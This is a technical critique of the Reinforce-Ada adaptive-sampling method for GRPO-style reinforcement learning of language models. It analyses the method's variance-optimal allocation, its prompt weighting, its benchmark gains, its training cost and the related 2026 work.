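Once the gradient includes each prompt's full weight, extra responses only reduce noise. If a prompt has weight w and the update from one response has standard deviation σ, averaging n responses gives a variance of w²σ²/n. One more response reduces that variance by about w²σ²/n². For a fixed total number of responses, the total noise is lowest when this reduction is equal across prompts, which makes n proportional to w · σ.

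Xiong and colleagues assume that gradients are about equally large for all prompts, so σ depends only on how much the reward varies, and is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). With the log objective's weight of 1/p, the best number of responses is proportional to √((1 − p)/p). With the ordinary objective's weight of 1, it is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Here is how each rule divides 24 responses among three prompts:

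| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log objective, √((1 − p)/p) | 16.6 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary objective, √(p(1 − p)) | 6.5 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| Est, 1/√p | 13.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

The hard prompt should get the most responses under the log objective, but under the ordinary objective it should tie for the fewest. Compared with giving each prompt eight responses, the best split cuts the variance by 38% under the log objective and by only 6% under the ordinary one. Using the log objective's split under the ordinary objective would raise the variance by 85%.

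Est's rule is best for a method without a baseline, but Est has one. This mismatch is probably harmless and may be useful, since a group of 1.8 responses is too small to have a meaningful mean.

Seq-Balance fits the theory less well. With a quota of two correct and two incorrect responses, rounds of four and a cap of 32, it draws about 19 responses at a pass rate of 0.1, 7 at 0.5 and 19 at 0.9. The first two numbers are close to the log objective's rule, but the number at 0.9 is ten times too high. Xiong and colleagues defend the extra draws on easy prompts by saying that collecting failures "intuitively corresponds" to GRPO's emphasis on pass rates near 0 and 1. They also argue that rare failures keep the gradient from vanishing once the model gets most answers right, and that this is why Seq-Balance ends up ahead of Seq-Pos. This second argument is plausible, but it doesn't follow from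 the log objective, which gives easy prompts the least weight.

### What GRPO's division does

The same derivation leads to GRPO's formula. Each response's contribution is multiplied by w/n, the prompt's weight divided by its number of responses. With w = 1/p and n proportional to √((1 − p)/p), this factor is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The advantage becomes

(r − p) / √(p(1 − p))

which is the reward minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation. Xiong and colleagues offer this as an explanation for a step that GRPO's designers had introduced as a heuristic.

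But GRPO samples every prompt equally often, so it applies only half of the recipe. Davis and Recht show that under uniform sampling, the division gives ∇p a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 · arcsin(√p). The weight is 3.3 at a pass rate of 0.1, 2 at 0.5 and 3.3 at 0.9. GRPO therefore favours hard prompts less than the log objective does, and it also favours easy ones. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that the extra weight on easy prompts contributes to the loss of variety in responses that researchers often see after GRPO training.

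Those weights assume large groups. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for any group size. For groups of four, the weight is 1.69 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 1.62 at 0.5. For groups of sixteen, the weights are 2.8 and 1.9. So GRPO with four responses, the main baseline in the Reinforce-Ada experiments, hardly favours hard prompts.

### A balanced group overweights hard prompts

The factor of 1/p̂ in the text of version 3 is meant to restore the weight that Seq-Pos and Seq-Balance lose when they cut each pool down to a small, balanced group, but choosing a balanced group also introduces another weight.

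Correct responses have an average score of ∇p / p. Since the average over all responses is zero, incorrect ones must have an average score of −∇p / (1 − p). In a balanced group, half the responses get an advantage of 1 − p and half get −p, so the average update is

½ · [(1 − p)/p + p/(1 − p)] · ∇p = ((1 − p)² + p²) / (2p(1 − p)) · ∇p

At a pass rate of 0.1, the weight is already 4.6 before any correction. Multiplying it by 1/p raises it to 46, but the correct weight for the log objective is 10.

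| Update | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log objective | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Balanced group | 4.6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Balanced group, times 1/p | 46 | 2 | 5.1 |
| Random group, times 1/p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

These weights are calculated, not measured in the paper. They assume that p is known exactly and that both halves of the group are always filled. Seq-Pos often finds only one correct response to a hard prompt. With one correct and three incorrect responses, the weight at p = 0.1 is 2.3 before applying the multiplier and 23 after. The estimate p̂ is also too high on hard prompts, which shrinks the multiplier somewhat, but neither effect brings the weight back to 10.

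For very hard prompts, the weight given in the text of version 3 grows like 1/(2p²). This corresponds to γ = 2 in Zheng's family, well past the log objective, and at that value rare successes produce very large, noisy updates. Version 3's claim that the procedure is "mathematically optimizing the weighted non-linear objective" is therefore wrong for the log objective.

The pseudocode leaves out the 1/p̂ factor and comes closer to the log objective. It gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 about 4.6 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5, compared with 5 times under the log objective. It still overweights easy prompts. Choosing the group at random would fix both problems, but the group would often contain no correct response. Another option is to keep the balanced group and weight correct responses by 2p and incorrect ones by 2(1 − p). This would restore the proportions in which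 the model produces them, and the 1/p factor would then give exactly the log objective.

### The case for prompts the model solves half the time

Several papers from 2026 give extra samples to prompts of medium difficulty. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* keeps the ordinary objective and finds that the variance of a prompt's update is proportional to p(1 − p). Its method, VIP, gives each prompt one response plus a number proportional to √(p(1 − p)), within upper and lower limits, when used with one of the two advantage formulas the paper studies. This nearly matches the rule for the ordinary objective in the table above.

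Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?*, derive the same principle, that samples should be proportional to σ, but in practice they replace σ with p(1 − p) rather than its square root. The three prompts would then get 5, 14 and 5 responses. If the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), this gives the second prompt so many extra responses that the total noise is exactly the same as with eight responses each.

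Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, base their argument on the size of the gradient instead of its noise. They prove that GRPO's gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards, which peaks when half the responses are correct. Their method, VIGOR, samples in rounds like Reinforce-Ada but makes nearly the opposite choices. If a prompt's first four responses are all wrong, Seq-Balance keeps sampling, while VIGOR ranks the prompt last for further samples. If two are right and two are wrong, Seq-Balance stops, while VIGOR ranks the prompt first. VIGOR reached a target accuracy in mathematics with up to 2.3 times fewer responses than the methods it was compared with. The theorem supports VIGOR less strongly than this result does, because it sets only an upper limit on the gradient, and a large gradient doesn't necessarily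 lead to more progress later.

The VIP experiments also included a rule based on inverse accuracy, which favours hard prompts. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model averaged 9.7% with VIP, 6.8% with inverse accuracy and 3.4% with equal sampling. On the 2025 edition, the scores were 6.4%, 3.3% and 2.3%. This is some evidence against favouring hard prompts, though each edition has only 30 problems. But VIP's analysis averages the update over each prompt's own responses, so extra samples reduce noise without giving the prompt more weight. Under that objective, the derivation above already implies that inverse accuracy should do worse. The experiment doesn't test inverse accuracy with the log objective.

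The two sides agree about the noise. Xiong and colleagues write in their appendix that, under the ordinary objective, the extra samples should go to prompts with pass rates near 0.5. The two sides disagree about whether raising the pass rate by one percentage point is worth more on a prompt the model usually fails than on one it solves half the time.

Which prompts should get the extra samples may depend on how people will use the model. If they take a single answer to each question, average accuracy is the natural measure, since every point of accuracy counts the same. If they can generate many answers and check them, it matters more that the model can solve a problem at all, and the log objective rewards this directly because it is a weighted sum of pass@k terms. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result for advantages of the form c(p) ·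 (r − b). They find that the weight c(p) controls how performance scales with test-time compute, while the baseline b controls training stability. Their method adjusts the weight automatically during training, so it doesn't commit to a single objective from the start.

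## How large are the gains, and what do they cost?

Xiong and colleagues tested Reinforce-Ada on four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5-Math models, Qwen3-4B-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-instruct. They trained on Open-R1 problems after removing duplicates, problems whose reference solutions failed the checker, and problems with no correct response in 16 tries. Every run lasted 600 steps. Each update used four responses per prompt, which Reinforce-Ada could choose from up to 32 sampled responses.

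The trained models then took four mathematics tests: MATH500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and a set of 230 problems from recent competitions such as AIME. Each model answered every problem 32 times, and its score is the share of correct answers. The table gives the average over the four tests, weighted by number of problems.

| Model | GRPO, n = 4 | Seq-Pos | Seq-Balance | Gain of Seq-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
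| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.3 | 46.1 | 47.6 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 54.6 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-instruct | 27.9 | 28.8 | 29.1 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-instruct | 66.5 | 67.4 | 67.6 | +1.1 |

Seq-Balance beat GRPO on all four tests with every model, though sometimes by very little. On the competition problems, for example, Qwen3-4B scored 38.8% with Seq-Balance and 38.5% with GRPO.

### Larger groups close most of the gap

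GRPO with n = 4 is a weak opponent, because it generates only four responses per prompt and Reinforce-Ada may generate eight times as many. For the smallest model, version 3 adds runs with larger groups, a DAPO run and the Est variant:

| Method, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, n = 4 | 45.3 |
| DAPO | 45.9 |
| GRPO, n = 8 | 46.1 |
| Seq-Pos | 46.1 |
| Est | 46.5 |
| GRPO, n = 16 | 47.3 |
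| Seq-Balance | 47.6 |

Most of Seq-Balance's 2.3-point gain is available without adaptive sampling, since raising GRPO's group size from 4 to 16 adds 2.0 points. Est scores 0.4 points higher than GRPO with a group size of 8, which has a comparable sampling budget. The text of version 3 ranks Est first among the variants, but in these results it scores 1.1 points lower than Seq-Balance.

Seq-Balance reaches its score with fewer samples than GRPO needs at n = 16, and it also computes gradients on fewer responses. With 512 prompts per step, it uses 2,048 responses in the update, while GRPO at n = 16 uses 8,192. The smaller update is a better argument for Reinforce-Ada than the 0.3-point difference.

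For the other three models, the paper doesn't compare Reinforce-Ada with DAPO or with larger groups, so their gains of 1.1 to 1.3 points could come from adaptive sampling or simply from generating more responses.

The methods also differ in more than how much they sample. Seq-Balance trains on balanced groups, takes its baseline from the whole pool and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The main comparison doesn't include the run needed to isolate the effect of stopping early, which would always draw 32 responses and then build the group of four in the same way.

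### Hours of training

On eight H100 processors, an average training step took this long:

| Model | GRPO, n = 4 | Seq-Pos | Seq-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 102 s | 228 s (2.2×) | 290 s (2.8×) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 236 s | 333 s (1.4×) | 375 s (1.6×) |

Over 600 steps, the smaller model needs 17 hours with GRPO and 48 with Seq-Balance. The larger one needs 39 and 63.

Extra sampling lengthens the training step by a smaller fraction for the larger model, partly because its gradient computation takes longer, and that computation is the same for every method that trains on four responses per prompt. The extra sampling also took less time in absolute terms. With Seq-Balance, it added 139 seconds for the larger model and 188 for the smaller one, even though each of the larger model's responses takes more computation. The larger model probably produces correct responses in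 earlier rounds, so it needs fewer of them. Rounds are also slow because the next one can't start until the longest response in the current one is finished, and only a few prompts may still be active by the last rounds.

Seq-Pos generates fewer extra responses as the model improves, because most prompts soon get a correct one. Seq-Balance's extra sampling falls at first, then rises after about 300 steps, when incorrect responses have become scarce. Its step time stays roughly flat throughout training.

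In Xiong and colleagues' plots of training reward against steps, Reinforce-Ada moves ahead of GRPO within the first 50 to 150 steps and stays ahead. The advantage would look smaller plotted against hours, because in the time GRPO takes for 600 steps, Seq-Balance completes about 211 on the smaller model and 378 on the larger one. It therefore saves time only if it matches GRPO's final result in fewer steps than that.

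### The claimed speed-up

According to the abstract of version 3, Reinforce-Ada converges "up to 2×" faster than GRPO with the same inference budget. The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but it is measured in generated responses rather than hours, and the 2× speedup is the best case.

We can't tell from the final scores whether the method learns twice as fast, because a method that does could still finish only slightly ahead. But the scores do show that a faster start brought little lasting benefit on the 1.5B model, where the final lead was 0.4 points in the comparison closest to equal budgets.

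A more direct measure is the number of responses a method needs to reach a chosen accuracy. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports this for another adaptive method, Pilot-Commit, on four models. GRPO needed 1.5 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit on three of them and 1.9 times as many on the largest, with 14 billion parameters. A factor of two is therefore a plausible best case for adaptive sampling, though 1.5 may be more typical.

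### How much could be chance?

Xiong and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Sampling the test answers adds little noise, because with 32 answers to each of roughly 1,700 problems, the standard error of an average score is at most about 0.2 points. Training adds more noise, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce noticeably different models.

*DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared ways of adjusting the mix of mathematics, logic and science prompts during training, using Qwen2.5-7B and 12 matched seeds per method. Three adaptive mixes beat a fixed one by 0.2 to 0.6 points on average, but all three 95% confidence intervals included zero. The width of those intervals implies that the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 to 1.2 points.

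If the noise is similar for Reinforce-Ada, leads of 0.3 and 0.4 points from single runs are indistinguishable from zero. A gain of 1.2 points on one model would not be convincing either. But the average gain over GRPO with groups of four is 1.5 points across the four models. If the errors are independent and about one point each, the standard error of that average is about 0.5. The ranking is also the same on every model, with Seq-Balance first, Seq-Pos second and GRPO last. So Seq-Balance probably beats GRPO with groups of four, but the evidence that it beats GRPO with groups of sixteen is very weak.

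### The scores predate the new theory

The scores for Seq-Pos and Seq-Balance are identical in versions 1 and 3, so the experiments appear to test the version 1 update, without the 1/p̂ factor that the text of version 3 adds.

The results for the sequential variants therefore can't show that the factor helps or that training remains stable with it. The algorithm as written in version 3 has no published scores.

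### Training on harder prompts

After about 200 steps, most of the original training prompts are so easy that two rounds of sampling find the required correct responses. Xiong and colleagues therefore made a harder training set from prompts with only one or two correct responses in 16 tries.

| Model | Training prompts | GRPO | Seq-Balance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | moderate | 45.3 | 47.6 | +2.3 |
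| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | hard | 41.9 | 45.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | moderate | 53.3 | 54.6 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | hard | 51.3 | 53.9 | +2.6 |

The gain grows by 1.3 points on both models, as expected if Reinforce-Ada works by recovering rare successes, although GRPO again has only four responses per prompt, a severe disadvantage on this set.

Yet both methods produce worse models from the hard prompts than from the moderate ones. On the 1.5B model, Seq-Balance with hard prompts is about as accurate as plain GRPO with moderate prompts. Adaptive sampling reduces the accuracy lost by training on overly hard data, but choosing easier data gave better overall accuracy. The exception is competition problems, on which the 7B model scored 24.9% after Seq-Balance training on hard prompts and 23.7% after training on moderate ones.

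To see where the improvement occurs, Xiong and colleagues grouped about 5,000 prompts from the hard training set by how often the untrained model solved them in 16 tries. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Untrained model's success rate | Prompts | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | Seq-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ("extremely hard") | 984 | 0 | 34.1 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| up to 0.2 ("hard") | 3,082 | 8.9 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 48.3 |
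| 0.2 to 0.5 ("medium") | 870 | 29.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| above 0.5 ("easy") | 63 | 61.5 | 68.7 | 55.8 | 71.5 |

Seq-Balance scores highest in every row. It beats GRPO by 2.6 points on the extremely hard prompts, 0.8 on the medium ones and nearly 3 on the easy ones. This fits its sampling, which gives the most responses to the hardest and easiest prompts.

However, the table measures how well the models learned the prompts they were trained on. The "extremely hard" label is also misleading. A prompt entered this training set only if the model solved it once or twice in 16 tries. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.1, a second set of 16 tries would contain no success 19% of the time, and the extremely hard group makes up 19.7% of the sample. Many of these prompts are probably ordinary hard ones that the model failed by chance in the second set. Some must be harder, because after training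 the models still do clearly worse on this group than on the hard one.

The same selection effect distorts the improvements over the untrained model. That model's accuracy in the first row is exactly zero, which suggests that the same responses were used to sort the prompts and to score it. If so, its scores are too low in the first row, which includes prompts on which it was unlucky, and too high in the last row, which includes prompts on which it was lucky.

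This affects the claim that DAPO harms performance on easy prompts. Xiong and colleagues suggest that DAPO discards prompts with high pass rates, so the model stops training on them. They may be right, but part of the 5.7-point drop could come from an inflated starting score. On 63 prompts, the drop amounts to fewer than four prompts' worth of correct answers. Selection can't explain why GRPO and Seq-Balance improved on the same prompts.

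### Variety and repeated attempts

Researchers use entropy to track the loss of variety during training. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. A model with low entropy may score well on its first attempt but gain little from further attempts, because it repeats the same solution.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, Reinforce-Ada earned a higher reward than GRPO at the same entropy. On the other two models, version 1 describes the trade-off between reward and entropy as comparable. Version 3 adds that larger groups don't improve this trade-off for GRPO, so adaptive sampling may offer a benefit that drawing more samples for every prompt doesn't. Xiong and colleagues attribute the preserved variety to incorrect responses, which make the model less likely to become overconfident in a single approach.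 This could explain why Seq-Balance keeps more variety than Seq-Pos, but no experiment varies only the share of incorrect responses.

Reinforce-Ada has a modest effect on performance over repeated attempts. It has the highest pass@k when k is 8 or less, and its lead shrinks as k grows. Some narrowing is inevitable because every method solves more problems with more attempts, but a method that strongly favoured hard prompts should do especially well at large k. The larger lead at small k is therefore another reason not to treat these runs as a test of the log objective.

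### Evidence from other groups

A literature search in December 2026 found no independent replication of Reinforce-Ada and no later paper that uses it as a baseline. Several papers cite it but test other methods. For example, *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses VIP to represent adaptive allocation. VIP is the method from *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

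The broader idea of adaptive sampling has more support. The most extensive comparison is in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, published in October 2026. It added AdaRoll-GRPO's allocation policy to GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It tested each on 14 combinations of model and dataset, including logic and common-sense questions, with the same total number of responses as standard GRPO. Accuracy rose in all 42 comparisons. On the MATH dataset, the gains over plain GRPO ranged from 1.2 points for a small Qwen model to 6.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

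AdaRoll-GRPO's gains were larger on datasets with a wider spread of difficulty, as one would expect if the allocation itself produced them. The exact figures are less reliable, because the results have no error bars and the developers chose their allocation goal after comparing six candidates on the same test sets. The largest gain, 11.2 points on a common-sense dataset called CoLoTa, seems to amount to 19 questions out of 170, since all the CoLoTa scores are multiples of 1/170.

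One of the goals compared, finding a correct response to as many questions as possible, resembles Seq-Pos. Another, raising the lowest reward variance in the batch, resembles Seq-Balance because it requires both correct and incorrect responses to every question. The variance goal gave higher accuracy in 10 of the 14 combinations, so the advantage of collecting both kinds of response doesn't seem limited to Reinforce-Ada's own experiments.

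*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tested a method called AERO on a small Qwen mathematics model. AERO used half as much computation as GRPO and scored 0.5 points higher, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). With its sampling budget halved, GRPO used about as much computation as AERO and scored 2.4 points lower (p = 0.004).

Outside mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to operate a computer system, query databases, shop online and analyse tables. VIP averaged between 8.5 and 11.1 attempts per task, out of a maximum of 16, and still outscored GRPO, which always used 16, on all four benchmarks. Its lead was 4.4 points for online shopping but only 0.3 for databases, and on the computer-system tasks its scores varied across seeds by more than its lead. Because VIP favours tasks of medium difficulty, these results support adaptive sampling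 but not Reinforce-Ada's emphasis on hard prompts.

*Orchard* (2026), a framework for training software agents, uses a rule much closer to Seq-Balance. It keeps generating attempts at a programming task until it can form a fixed-size group whose success rate falls within a target range. Each attempt is long and runs in its own software environment, so uniform groups waste more compute than in mathematics, but each additional attempt also takes more compute.

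Xiong and colleagues themselves tested only mathematics, citing limited resources. Their models were small even by 2025 standards and are far behind the best models of late 2026. The tests are also dated. Qwen3-4B already scores above 90% on MATH500 with plain GRPO, and the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer rules out the much longer solutions that stronger reasoning models write.
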